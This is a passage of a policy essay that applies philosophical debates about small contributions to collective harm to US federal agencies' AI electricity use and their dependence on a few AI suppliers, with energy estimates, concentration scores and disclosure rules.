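Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, replies that people who excuse an act by saying it makes no difference usually have their facts wrong. He is defending consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results, so he has no grounds for condemning an act that could not change anything. His main example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases do not affect how many chickens the butcher orders, but about one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. Each purchase therefore adds one chicken to the butcher's orders on average, the same as if he ordered each bird separately.

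Electricity capacity can work the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utility adds a block of 50 megawatts each time demand passes another multiple of 50, and that an agency's new AI service draws 1 megawatt. If the agency has no idea where demand stands, it should assume that every position between two multiples is equally likely. The service then has a 1 in 50 chance of causing the utility to add 50 megawatts, so its expected effect is 1/50 × 50, or 1 megawatt. For a block of *B* megawatts and a draw of *d*, where *d* is no larger than *B*, the chance is *d*/*B* and the expected effect is *d*/*B* × *B* = *d*, so the size of the block doesn't matter.

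More than one agency can make a difference to the same harm. Kagan first supposes that only the one that arrives at the wrong moment does, then corrects this, and his correction matches the earlier case of the forty-one agencies on one grid. If a butcher sells exactly 50 chickens in a day, any one of the 50 customers could have prevented the order of a second crate of 25. If he sells 67, none of them could have. A customer who doesn't know the day's total still has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference.

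Parfit (1981) uses the example of voting to argue that a busy official is not entitled to ignore a 1 in 50 chance, or even a 1 in 50,000 chance. On one estimate, a vote for the better presidential candidate has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the election. But the benefit would go to all Americans, who then numbered well over 200 million, so the vote's expected benefit is more than twice the average American's gain from that candidate winning.

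This reply needs a threshold somewhere, and pain does not seem to have one. Kagan argues that it must. If the torturers' victim is asked after each switch whether he is in pain, he says no with no switches on and yes with a thousand on, so his answer changes at some switch, and that switch made a difference he could feel. Julia Nefsky disagrees in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), a short account of her research. She holds that in some cases one act has no chance of making a difference. The dispute matters less for power grids, whose capacity limits engineers can state in megawatts.

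### When there is known slack

Mark Budolfson makes a more practical objection in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018). He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Crossing that threshold would have a large effect, but anyone who knows his sales record knows that he will almost certainly not sell exactly 18,001 shirts, so buying one shirt has almost no expected effect.

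Kagan's 1 in 25 is therefore right only for somebody who knows nothing about where the threshold lies, and people usually know something. Budolfson thinks that real supply chains nearly always contain some slack, and that the slack's reliability matters more than its size. Kagan accepts that such knowledge matters. He says that if someone proved to him that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken today, there would be no consequentialist objection to his buying the sixty-seventh. In a separate paper on climate change, Budolfson defends the general principle that nobody has to do what they know to be both burdensome and futile, which is perhaps the best principle an agency could appeal to.

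If the utility has 300 megawatts to spare and demand is flat, the chance that one more megawatt will trigger a new block is close to zero. But learning more can also raise an agency's expected effect. Suppose it learns that demand is within 5 megawatts of triggering the next block, but not exactly how close. Its chance of triggering the block is then 1 in 5, and its expected effect is 10 megawatts, ten times what it draws.

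Slack also runs out when demand is growing. If demand in a region rises by 50 megawatts a year, the utility will build the next block anyway, but an agency's extra megawatt makes it build that block, and every later one, about a week sooner. The utility then has 50 extra megawatts for one fiftieth of the time, which averages 1 megawatt, the same as Kagan's answer. Budolfson's objection is therefore most convincing where demand is flat or the slack is permanent.

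He also applies it to household electricity. Turning off the lights, he says, lowers a meter reading by an amount that disappears when the company adds up its meters, so power stations will almost certainly generate as much as before. This example is weaker than the T-shirt one. Richard can keep unsold shirts for a month, but a grid has to match generation to demand from second to second and, apart from batteries and other storage, keeps almost no stock. On average, then, power stations don't have to generate the electricity that people don't use. A grid's slack is spare generating capacity, which doesn't offset the fuel burned to power an agency's systems.

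The excuse is therefore stronger for some AI harms than for others. It is weak for carbon emissions, because an agency adds a small but real amount whatever others do. For new power stations, its strength depends on how much spare capacity there is and how fast demand is growing. The excuse is also stronger for a single query than for a contract. A supplier is unlikely to buy another server because one more employee asked a question, but it plans its data centres around forecasts, and a contract covering 10,000 people may well affect a forecast.

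Dependence on a shared supplier has a threshold too. In the earlier example, a supplier's rivals could take on thirty of its customers if it failed. An agency that joins ten others adds almost nothing to the danger, but once the supplier has thirty agencies, each new one adds another that would have no replacement supplier. The excuse is weakest for correlated errors, since in the example of the three benefit programmes, using a different model at just one of them would have spared most of the people left with nothing.

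### Duties that do not depend on making a difference

Several philosophers think that a small contributor can have a duty even if her contribution changes nothing. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, uses another of Parfit's examples. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in the desert, and ten thousand people nearby have a pint of water each. If they all pour their pints into a cart, the water will relieve the men's thirst, but each pint adds only a ten-thousandth of a pint to each man's share, too little to feel.

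Nefsky's solution is that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Roughly, adding a pint helps if the men's thirst might or might not be relieved, and if having too few pints could be part of the reason it isn't and having enough could be part of the reason it is. The pint doesn't help if a rescue party is certain to arrive in time. On this account, an agency has a reason to save power when the region might or might not get through the summer without an overload, but no such reason when the utility already has ample supply. Critics, including James Fanciullo in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, doubt that this kind of helping gives anyone much of a reason to act. An official with limited time also has to choose between good causes, and Howard Nye and his co-authors (2024) argue that reasons to contribute should be proportional to expected benefits, which leads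 back to calculations like Kagan's.

Nefsky has a separate objection to those calculations. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* she compares Ms. Lavish, who heats an indoor pool, flies off for weekends and drives her SUV for fun most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who uses hardly any energy but occasionally drives an old Toyota to the woods for a hike. One of Lavish's drives and one of Green's can produce the same emissions and the same enjoyment. If we judge each trip separately, we must then condemn both or neither, and Nefsky finds both conclusions implausible. She prefers a duty to keep one's emissions low enough over time, which Lavish breaks and Green does not. This is a reason to review everything an agency runs in a year together. Reviewing each use separately would treat a department that puts AI into every form it sends out the same as one with a single modest tool.

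*Taxing Meat* (Giubilini, Birkl and colleagues, 2017) relies on fairness instead. When farms give animals antibiotics, bacteria become resistant and the drugs stop working on people. The paper accepts that one shopper's meat makes no perceptible difference to this. But meat-eaters are a random collection of people, so the responsibility has to fall on them individually, and fairness requires each to carry a share of the burden. On this view, a shopper is to blame for contributing to antibiotic resistance without doing her part to prevent it or make up for it, but not for the resistance as a whole. The paper proposes collecting her share through a tax on meat from animals treated with antibiotics.

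Nefsky objects to such approaches because it is odd to call a useless contribution someone's share. If giving water matters only because it shows solidarity with the thirsty men, one could instead keep the water and hold up a banner. A tax partly avoids this objection, because the money does some good even if the taxed purchase did no measurable harm.

Fair shares also depend on information. Giubilini and colleagues do not hold shoppers fully responsible until labels tell them how farmers use antibiotics and what that leads to. An agency whose vendor gives no energy figures is in much the same position, but unlike a shopper, it can require them in the contract. Even with good labels, Giubilini and colleagues do not rely on shoppers alone. They cite Sweden, which banned growth-promoting antibiotics in 1986 at its farmers' request, and where antibiotic use in animals had fallen by about 55%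 by 1999.

In *Being implicated* (2021), Gunnar Björnsson considers what blame might remain for the outcome itself. He adapts Held's example of the man under the collapsed building so that three passers-by each hear his cries and walk on, though any two of them could have lifted the beam. None of them alone explains his death, but Björnsson argues that each is still "implicated" in it, because each one's failure to care enough is part of a normal explanation of why he died. In this sense, an official who never asked about power because she didn't care would be implicated in an overload, while one who had no reason to ask would not.

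The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that people who contribute a little to an injustice can have a duty to address it without being guilty of it. Her main example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006) was people who buy clothes made in sweatshops. Under what she called the liability model, identifying a guilty party tends to clear everyone else. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the processes behind an injustice shares a responsibility to change those processes, even if they broke no rule. They can meet this responsibility only by acting with others. How much each person should do depends on their power to change things, how much they benefit from the current processes, how much they would gain from change, and whether they belong to a group that can already act together.

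Young's list does not include the size of the contribution. A department that can influence a supplier's terms would have more to do than a small commission using the same amount of electricity, and members of the council of chief AI officers would have more to do than agencies outside it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), argued that people who have a responsibility to act and do nothing for years become at fault for those years. Nussbaum seems right, and her point makes Young's model more useful for agencies, since a council that ignored its duty could not keep claiming that the duty concerned only the future.

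### Who researchers think should answer for computing

For *Responsibility for the Environmental Impact of Data-Intensive Research* (2024), Gabrielle Samuel interviewed 26 UK health researchers who do large-scale computing, out of 145 she had invited. The interviews took place in early 2022. Five of the researchers did not accept that their role made them responsible for their energy use. Some of the five thought that innovative work justified the energy use. Others said it was too small to worry about, and one compared it with manufacturing and Bitcoin.

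Most of the other researchers felt responsible but did not know what to do about it. Their institutions or outside cloud companies ran the computers, and nobody told the researchers how much energy a job had used. One complained that computing was free, so people thought less about whether they needed to run something. Another assumed the university was handling the problem: "you have to assume the university, someone there is dealing with that". Most wanted mandatory rules, including rules for themselves. Samuel warns that rules aimed at individuals can shift blame away from institutions and encourage box-ticking.

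The interviewees were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues, and Samuel does not present the results as representative. They also spoke before chatbots became common at work. But their situation is close to that of an agency official who uses a vendor's cloud and never sees a meter. A few called their own use too small to matter, but more wanted somebody to set a limit for everyone, just as the Swedish farmers asked for a common rule.

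### What courts have done with the excuse

Governments have used the small-contribution argument in climate litigation. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), states and others challenged the US Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The agency argued that such rules would do too little about Massachusetts's shrinking coastline for the state to have a right to sue, particularly with emissions rising in China and India. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the agency was wrong to assume that "a small incremental step, because it is incremental" can never be challenged in a federal court, since agencies seldom solve an enormous problem all at once. He noted that American transport produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Chief Justice John Roberts replied in dissent that rules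 for new vehicles would reduce only a fraction of 4% of global greenhouse gas emissions. On this point the majority decided only that Massachusetts could sue, not how much anyone had to cut emissions.

The Dutch Supreme Court went further in *Urgenda* (2019), a case an environmental foundation brought against the Netherlands. It upheld an order that the state cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The state had pointed out that Dutch emissions were a small part of the world's total. The court answered that accepting this argument would let any country escape its part of the responsibility by pointing to other countries or to its own small share. It added that "no reduction is negligible" (in the English translation), because every cut leaves more room in the carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit without dangerous warming.

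Both courts rejected the excuse because they found that the contribution did make a difference, so neither had to decide whether a contributor has a duty when its part changes nothing. Their reasoning suits carbon, where every tonne adds to the total, but would be little help against the eleventh customer of a supplier whose rivals have room for thirty. They were also judging the emissions of a whole country or of all its vehicles, a far larger contribution than one agency's AI tools could make.

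In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice considered how one state can be held responsible for harm that nearly all states cause. The judges unanimously found that states have a duty to take proper care to prevent significant harm to the climate. The duty covers harm that builds up from many states' acts, even where each state's share is hard to determine, and an injured state can pursue one polluter without pursuing them all. To get compensation, however, it must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful conduct and its own damage. The court called this link "more tenuous" for climate change than for local pollution, but not impossible to prove. The opinion is not binding, and the wrong it identifies is the failure to take proper care, not the emissions themselves.

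The court also considered it scientifically possible to work out each state's total contribution to global emissions. Nobody could yet do the same for a federal agency's AI systems, because agencies do not report how much electricity those systems use.

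## Measuring the electricity that many deployments use

An agency can estimate its AI electricity use without a meter. It needs to know how many tasks it runs in a year, how much energy each kind of task takes, how much extra power the data centre spends on things like cooling, and what share of the energy used to train the model it should carry. In symbols:

*E* = *P* × (1 + *r*) × (*n*₁*e*₁ + *n*₂*e*₂ + …)

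Here *n*₁ is the number of tasks of the first kind and *e*₁ is the energy that the servers use for one of them. *P* is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is all the electricity entering a data centre divided by the part that reaches its computers. *r* is the energy the supplier uses for training for every unit it uses to answer requests. Good values for *e* and *r* are hard to find.

### Energy for one task

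Google reported that the median Gemini prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. A watt-hour runs a 10-watt bulb for six minutes. Google also reported that this figure had fallen 33-fold over the previous twelve months, so the same prompt probably uses less energy now, but people increasingly give AI much longer jobs.

The figure also depends on what is counted. Google gets only 0.10 Wh for the same prompts if it counts only the AI chips at work. The higher figure includes the rest of the server, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and the building's overhead. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates from 13 sources and rescales them to cover the same equipment. The estimates for a short chat answer still range from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh, mainly because they cover models of very different sizes. But five estimates for the default ChatGPT or Gemini model, or for a large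 model in ordinary commercial use, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Bahi settles on 0.34 Wh, which is also the average that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in 2025 without explaining the method.

Longer tasks use far more electricity. Bahi gives 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer, in which the model works through hidden steps before replying, and 150 Wh for one task delegated to an agent, a program that calls a model many times and uses tools to finish a job. A software developer who uses coding agents all day accounts for about 2,150 Wh.

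Bahi acknowledges that the agent figures are the weakest in the database. They come from two analysts who multiplied the token counts in their own logs by an estimated energy per token (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). No supplier has published measurements for a leading commercial agent. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review from November, describes the energy use of agentic AI as "largely unexplored".

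Agents use so much energy largely because they reread the same text. Each time an agent calls the model, it sends its instructions, the files it has opened and a record of what it has done so far. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub Copilot's coding agent, whose median request carried about 68,000 tokens of context and produced 247 tokens of output. A median chat prompt has 750 to 1,050 tokens. Copilot's supplier caches most of the context, so the model processes only about 5,000 tokens afresh.

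One of Bahi's two analysts, Simon Couch, estimates 390 Wh per million fresh input tokens, 39 Wh per million cached tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. At those rates, the median Copilot request would use:

- 5,000 fresh tokens: 1.95 Wh
- 63,000 cached tokens: 2.46 Wh
- 247 output tokens: 0.48 Wh

The Copilot request comes to about 4.9 Wh, so thirty such requests would use roughly the 150 Wh that Bahi gives for a delegated task. Without the cache, a single request would use about 27 Wh. But suppliers don't disclose how much energy reading from a cache takes. The other analyst, Zeke Hausfather, tries values from 1% to 25% of the energy needed to process fresh text, which would put the Copilot request anywhere from 2.7 to 8.6 Wh.

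Estimates from other methods differ by more than that. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) uses a modelled estimate of 33.8 Wh for a GPT-5 prompt with heavy reasoning, 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output. Couch's rates would give about 7 Wh for the same token counts. The two estimates are for different models, but a fivefold gap is still large.

Experiments that compare agents with single calls find much smaller differences in energy use than the factor of 440 between Bahi's delegated task and a short answer. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) reports that, in tests on software tasks, the simplest agent set-up used 1.20 times as much energy as a model without an agent, and the most elaborate used 6.36 times as much. In *Energy per Successful Goal*, Panigrahy and Tyagi (2026) divide the energy of all attempts, including failures, by the number of goals achieved. *When Is Smaller Greener?*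 (2026) reports that, on this measure, agents used about four times as much energy as a single call, though they used less when a tool call replaced a long stretch of generated text.

The experiments compared different methods of doing the same job, while Bahi's ratio compares a short answer with a much longer job. An agency that switches work from a chatbot to an agent might therefore use a few times as much electricity. Increases of a hundredfold or more come from giving agents jobs that nobody would have given a chatbot.

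The median prompt is a poor basis for estimating total electricity use because it doesn't reflect how much the largest requests use. If 95 of every 100 requests are short ones that use 0.24 Wh each and five are agent tasks that use 150 Wh each, the median is 0.24 Wh but the average is 7.7 Wh, 32 times as much. A supplier could accurately report a lower median every year while its customers' total electricity use multiplied.

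### One large agency

Suppose an agency has 50,000 employees who all use AI on 250 days a year. Bahi's values already include the data centre's overhead, so *P* isn't needed here. The last column assumes that *r* is 0.25, meaning that the supplier uses one unit of energy for training for every four it uses to serve customers. This is a guess, since suppliers don't publish the ratio. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) concludes only that the balance has "shifted decisively" from training to use.

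| Use per employee per working day | Wh per employee per day (range) | Agency total per year | With training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 short chats | 6.8 (3.2–20) | 85 MWh | 106 MWh |
| 20 short chats, 3 reasoning answers | 21 (6.6–122) | 263 MWh | 328 MWh |
| 20 short chats, 3 reasoning answers, 1 agent task | 171 (67–412) | 2,140 MWh | 2,670 MWh |
| 20 short chats, 10 agent tasks | 1,507 (603–2,920) | 18,800 MWh | 23,500 MWh |

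The first row's electricity use is about what eight American homes use in a year. The last row's is about 220 times as much, or enough for roughly 1,800 homes. The ranges are wide, but the highest estimate for the first row is still far below the lowest for the last, so the mix of tasks affects the total here much more than uncertainty about any one task does.

The agency could move from the first row to the last without adding an entry to the federal inventory, because the entry for drafting documents looks the same whether a chatbot writes a paragraph or an agent works on a report for an hour.

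The number of users is not a much better guide to electricity use. If 2,000 of the employees were developers who used coding agents all day, their agents would use 1,075 MWh a year, nearly thirteen times as much as the short chats of all 50,000 employees. The IEA also points out that agents can run continuously with nobody waiting for an answer. A claims system that sent every incoming file to an agent might have no users in the ordinary sense.

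Earlier examples assumed that an agency's AI service draws half a megawatt. This agency would average that much with a little over two agent tasks per employee per working day, on top of the chats. But an overload depends on the draw at the busiest times. In the last row, the draw averages 2.2 megawatts over a year, but it would be 9.4 megawatts during office hours if all the work fell within 2,000 of them.

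An agency that runs models in its own server room would need to include *P* again. The IEA gives a PUE of about 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large data centres and 1.5 to 1.7 for older sites or those that organisations run for themselves. With a PUE of 1.6 instead of the 1.13 that Bahi uses, the figure in the first row would rise from 85 to about 120 MWh. The real increase would probably be larger, because a small installation spends more of its time idle.

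### The agency beside the world's data centres

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 million megawatt-hours, in 2025, according to the IEA. This was 17% more than in 2024 and about 1.7% of the world's total electricity use, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* gives as 28,600 TWh. The IEA's central projection for 2030 is about 950 TWh, and in November 2026 it was still warning of a possible doubling, according to the headline of Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Figures collected by Bahi show that Gartner, a market research firm, has a lower estimate for 2025, 447 TWh, but expects more than 1,200 TWh by 2030.

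AI's electricity use is growing faster. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA reports that AI-focused data centres, which have many servers with specialised AI chips, used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. It expects them to use about 465 TWh by 2030, more than triple the 2025 level. These figures don't cover all of AI's electricity use, because ordinary data centres run some AI too.

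Even the last row of the table comes to only about one part in 26,000 of the electricity the world's data centres used in 2025. If all of the roughly two million civilian federal employees worked that way, they would need about 0.75 TWh a year, or 0.16% of that total. Global percentages don't show local strain, though. The IEA notes that data centres account for as much as 20–30% of electricity demand in some of the states and metropolitan areas where they cluster.

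The IEA also found that suppliers' figures for electricity per query are too small to account for the capacity companies are seeking. Ten billion queries a day, at a generous 1 Wh each, would need about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres already use. Most of the capacity must therefore be for something else, such as training, video, agents or large organisations' systems. The companies that have published figures per query have not published how they expect to divide this capacity. Nor can anyone work out the future total from announced projects, because developers will not build everything they have asked to connect. In Texas, requests to connect large electricity users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 gigawatts in January 2026, while the highest demand the state's grid has ever met is 85 gigawatts.

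### Why an agency cannot see its own number

The agency's supplier, or the cloud company that hosts the supplier's model, meters the electricity. Its servers usually process many customers' requests together, so even the operator needs a rule to assign one agency a share of the meter reading. If the agency buys through a reseller, its request for a figure must pass through one more company.

Energy-tracking tools such as CarbonTracker measure the energy that chips use while one model trains or answers, but *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a gap in measuring agents, whose work may be spread over several models and machines. Customers without access to the chips cannot run these tools on them.

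An agency's best evidence is probably its bill. Suppliers generally charge for automated access by the token and list fresh input, cached input and output separately. These are the quantities used in Couch's method. Chatbot subscriptions are usually priced per user, so the bill shows how many people have access but not how much they use it.

Carbon accounts do not fill the gap. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard behind most corporate emissions reports, separates an organisation's emissions into those from fuel it burns (scope 1), those from electricity it buys (scope 2) and other indirect emissions in its supply chain (scope 3). Emissions from a data centre's electricity are scope 2 for the company that operates the building but scope 3 for an agency that buys a chatbot run there. The agency usually has to estimate them from what it spent on the service.

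Several organisations can therefore count the same tonne. Suppose an agency's AI use accounts for 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from a power station. The power company reports those tonnes under scope 1, the cloud company reports them under scope 2, and both the agency and the model developer that rents the cloud company's servers report them under scope 3. The four reports add up to 4,000 tonnes. The protocol accepts this overlap because each of the four could help reduce the emissions. But a government cannot find its total by adding suppliers' reports to agencies' reports. It has to count at one point in the chain, and only the agencies' end separates government use from everyone else's.

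It also makes sense to measure electricity in megawatt-hours before converting it to tonnes of emissions. Under one of the protocol's two methods for scope 2, a company that has bought enough renewable electricity contracts can report very low emissions even if the local grid was burning gas at the time. Technology companies signed about 40% of corporate deals of this kind in 2025, according to the IEA, so the difference between reported and local grid emissions can be large. Buying renewable certificates also doesn't relieve overloaded power lines.

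### Average, marginal and net figures

The estimates so far are averages, which divide the system's total consumption among its users. The marginal figure is how much consumption would change if one user left. Suppose a server draws 4 kilowatts when idle and 10 at full load, and ten agencies share it equally. Each agency's average share is 1 kilowatt, but if one agency leaves and the server stays on, the draw falls by only 0.6 kilowatts. The ten marginal figures add up to 6 kilowatts, which leaves out the 4 that the server draws when idle.

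An agency that stops using a model saves none of the energy already used to train it, though losing customers might persuade the supplier to train a smaller model next time. Training energy therefore counts toward an average figure but not a short-term marginal one. For emissions, the marginal figure can be higher than the average, because a grid that runs mostly on nuclear and wind power may still burn more gas when demand rises.

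Average figures are right for dividing up a total because they add up to it. Marginal figures are better for deciding whether a particular cut would help, which is the question Kagan and Budolfson disagreed about. If an agency used its average share to calculate the savings from switching off a chatbot, it would often overstate them.

Neither figure subtracts the energy that AI can save by replacing other activities. A tool that saves a claimant a ten-mile drive in a car that does 25 miles to the gallon saves about 13.5 kilowatt-hours of petrol, as much energy as 90 of Bahi's agent tasks use in electricity. If an agent saves a clerk an hour of reading, though, the clerk will probably spend that hour on another claim with the same computer switched on, so the office decides more claims but saves no electricity.

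Efficiency also lowers the cost of using AI, so people use it more, an effect the IEA calls the Jevons paradox. The IEA estimates that AI could save about 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if the obstacles to wider adoption disappeared, while faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1–4%. Neither estimate shows how much energy a benefits office's own tool saved. An agency deciding whether to buy a tool should look at its net energy use, but to judge the strain on a grid it needs the gross electricity use, because petrol that a claimant did not burn does not free any capacity on a power line.

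### Who has to disclose what

The most specific legal duty is in the EU's AI Act, which since August 2025 has required companies that offer a general-purpose AI model in Europe to document its "known or estimated energy consumption". A company that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, and many open-source models are exempt.

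An agency cannot work out its own electricity use from the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. Companies must show it to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but they do not have to publish it. They must also give certain information to businesses that build products on their models, but energy use is not included. The EU's voluntary code of practice has a documentation form with a field for the electricity used in training, but for everyday use the form includes only the amount of computation a benchmark task takes. Calculating a customer's electricity use from that figure would also require knowing the hardware and the customer's workload.

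The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive also requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report each year on matters such as their energy and water use, waste heat and renewable power. The EU publishes only combined figures for countries and for the EU as a whole, and the reports don't separate AI from other computing or one customer from another. An official could learn how much electricity data centres in Ireland use, but not how much of it the Irish tax authority's AI uses.

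No US federal rule requires AI companies to disclose the electricity that their models use. In February 2024, Senators Edward Markey and Martin Heinrich and two House members introduced a bill that would have told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to measure AI's environmental effects. Developers' reporting would have been voluntary, according to *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report*, from Markey's office, so agencies that wanted figures from their suppliers would still have had to ask for them. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

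GAO, the US government's auditor, has described the same gap. Its *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025) found that generative AI uses significant energy and water but that companies generally do not report the details. Most of the estimates it found covered the energy and carbon costs of training, although the IEA now attributes most of AI's consumption to use. Estimates of water use were scarce. According to a passage quoted in JD Supra's *Artificial Intelligence/Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects*, GAO could not establish what portion of data centres' electricity goes to generative AI. GAO gave policymakers five options, without recommending any, that ranged from keeping the status quo to improving data collection and reporting. Only better reporting would directly help an agency learn how much electricity its deployments use, and only if suppliers broke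 the figures down by customer.

Some communities have fought data centres without waiting for better data. In *AI First*, a report from a progressive think tank that wants to slow data centre construction, Yau, Haugen and colleagues (2026) count 48 projects worth $156 billion that local opposition helped to block or stall in 2025.

The opponents often objected to added pollution or to public subsidies for the companies. Blocking a project makes sense for people worried about pollution near the site, but it changes where or when a company can build without limiting anyone's use of AI. A supplier that loses one site can often serve the same customers from another, and an agency whose claims tool moved to a data centre in a different state would probably never know.

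## Measuring dependence on shared suppliers and the errors they spread

Agencies' reliance on suppliers can't be added up the way their megawatt-hours can, because what matters is whether they rely on the same suppliers. Economists usually use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. The index also works for concentration in the sense used here, the degree to which many users rely on the same few suppliers.

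### Scoring concentration

To calculate the index, take each supplier's share as a percentage, square it and add up the squares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

A supplier with the whole market scores 100², or 10,000. Two equal suppliers score 50² + 50², or 5,000, and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce it, so a market scoring 2,500 is as concentrated as one with four equal suppliers. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated, though the guidelines are about competition, not outages.

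An agency can work out its own score from its own contracts, but that score may be a poor guide to the government's. Here are four ways in which ten agencies of equal size might buy their AI:

| What the ten agencies buy | Each agency's score | Score for all ten together |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier each, all different | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| One supplier each, all the same | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two suppliers each, with no overlap | 5,000 | 500 |
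| The same two suppliers, split evenly | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Suppose ten agencies each rely on a different sole supplier, and a reviewer who is worried about lock-in tells them all to split their business evenly between the two market leaders. Each agency's concentration score halves, but the score for the government as a whole rises fivefold.

The government's combined score can't exceed the average of the agencies' scores, weighted by size, because a supplier's combined share is an average of its shares at the separate agencies, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. If every agency scored 1,500, the government would score 1,500 at most. But an agency with one main supplier scores close to the maximum of 10,000, so if most agencies are like this, the limit rules out almost nothing.

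The combined score also depends on how much each agency buys. For ten agencies that each have a different sole supplier, the score is 1,000 if they buy equal amounts, but 91² + 9 × 1², or 8,290, if one does 91% of the buying and the others do 1% each. The Defense Department accounts for almost all the potential value of the AI contracts that Denford and colleagues found, so its choice of supplier could largely determine a score based on contract value.

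The index measures how much AI can fail at once, and the average loss is the same whatever its value. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of shutting down in a given year, independently of the others. On average, the ten agencies lose 2% of their AI in all four arrangements. But if they all split their business evenly between the same two suppliers, there is a 4% chance that at least half of it stops. With ten different sole suppliers, that chance is less than one in a million. Losing half at once is much worse than losing a tenth five times, because the remaining suppliers have limited room for new customers.

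On the other hand, an agency whose only supplier fails loses the whole service, while one with two suppliers can carry on with the other. A low total score doesn't protect an agency with only one supplier, so the government needs to measure each agency's dependence as well as the total. It also needs some idea of how quickly an agency can switch suppliers.

### What the shares leave out

A model company usually rents computers from a cloud company, which fills its data centres with chips from a few makers. Each of these layers needs a separate score on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. If ten agencies use ten different model companies, the score for models is 1,000. If six of those companies rent from one cloud and four from another, the score for clouds is 60² + 40², or 5,200. If all ten run on one maker's chips, the score for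 chips is 10,000. A cloud outage can stop a service within minutes, while chips already in a data centre keep working after their maker goes out of business, so losing the maker would mainly delay new capacity. A score of 5,200 for clouds may therefore be more urgent than 10,000 for chips.

Resellers hide some of this dependence, because the supplier named in an agency's contract may not have built the model. Suppliers can also be tied to one another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has disclosed that Amazon Web Services and Google have a stake in the result of the lawsuit described below, according to FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*. An agency that bought Claude and Google's Gemini as backups for each other would be slightly less protected than its score suggested.

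Dependence on a supplier, unlike concentration, is measured in time. If an agency needs time *T* to replace a supplier but gets a shorter notice period *N*, it goes without the service for *T* − *N*. Two suppliers with equal market shares can have very different values of *T*. Staff can swap one drafting chatbot for another in an afternoon, but replacing a system integrated with the case files may take months.

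Staff skills are the hardest part to measure. Staff have to do the work by hand until the replacement arrives, and they may have forgotten how. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence from medicine. At four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies, doctors' detection rate in the procedures they still did without AI fell from 28.4% in the three months before the change to 22.4% in the three months after. The study did not assign patients at random, so other differences between the two periods may explain some of the fall. An agency could run a similar check by having claims staff decide a sample of files each quarter without the tool and comparing their accuracy with earlier quarters.

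### Suppliers in the federal inventory

The federal inventory is the obvious source for the shares. Government Executive reports that 102 of the 3,611 uses listed (2.8%) run on a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 (0.7%) on Claude, with most of the Claude uses at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. The whole list would score about 11 if each remaining use had its own supplier and about 9,300 if one company supplied them all. To narrow that range, we would need to know the supplier of nearly every use.

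Agencies have given much less than that. *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, AI Analytics' companion to its rebuild of OMB's file, reproduces whatever agencies entered as the supplier's name. The field is filled in for 115 of the 445 high-impact uses and blank for the other 330. A blank doesn't necessarily mean that the agency built the tool itself, and AI Analytics sensibly doesn't guess.

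The figure of 115 is too high, because at least eleven of the entries identify nobody. Four from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) read "Law Enforcement Sensitive (LES)", four from the FBI read "AI Service Provider", and others read "Not available" or "Vendor proprietary". Several more give open-source software, another government department or, in one case, the programming language Python. That leaves just under 100 entries, about 22% of the high-impact uses, that name an outside company, product or institution.

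The Justice and Homeland Security departments supplied 91 of the 115 answers. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 high-impact uses, more than any other agency, but at most two of them can be on the list. Any concentration score based on this field would mostly describe policing and border control.

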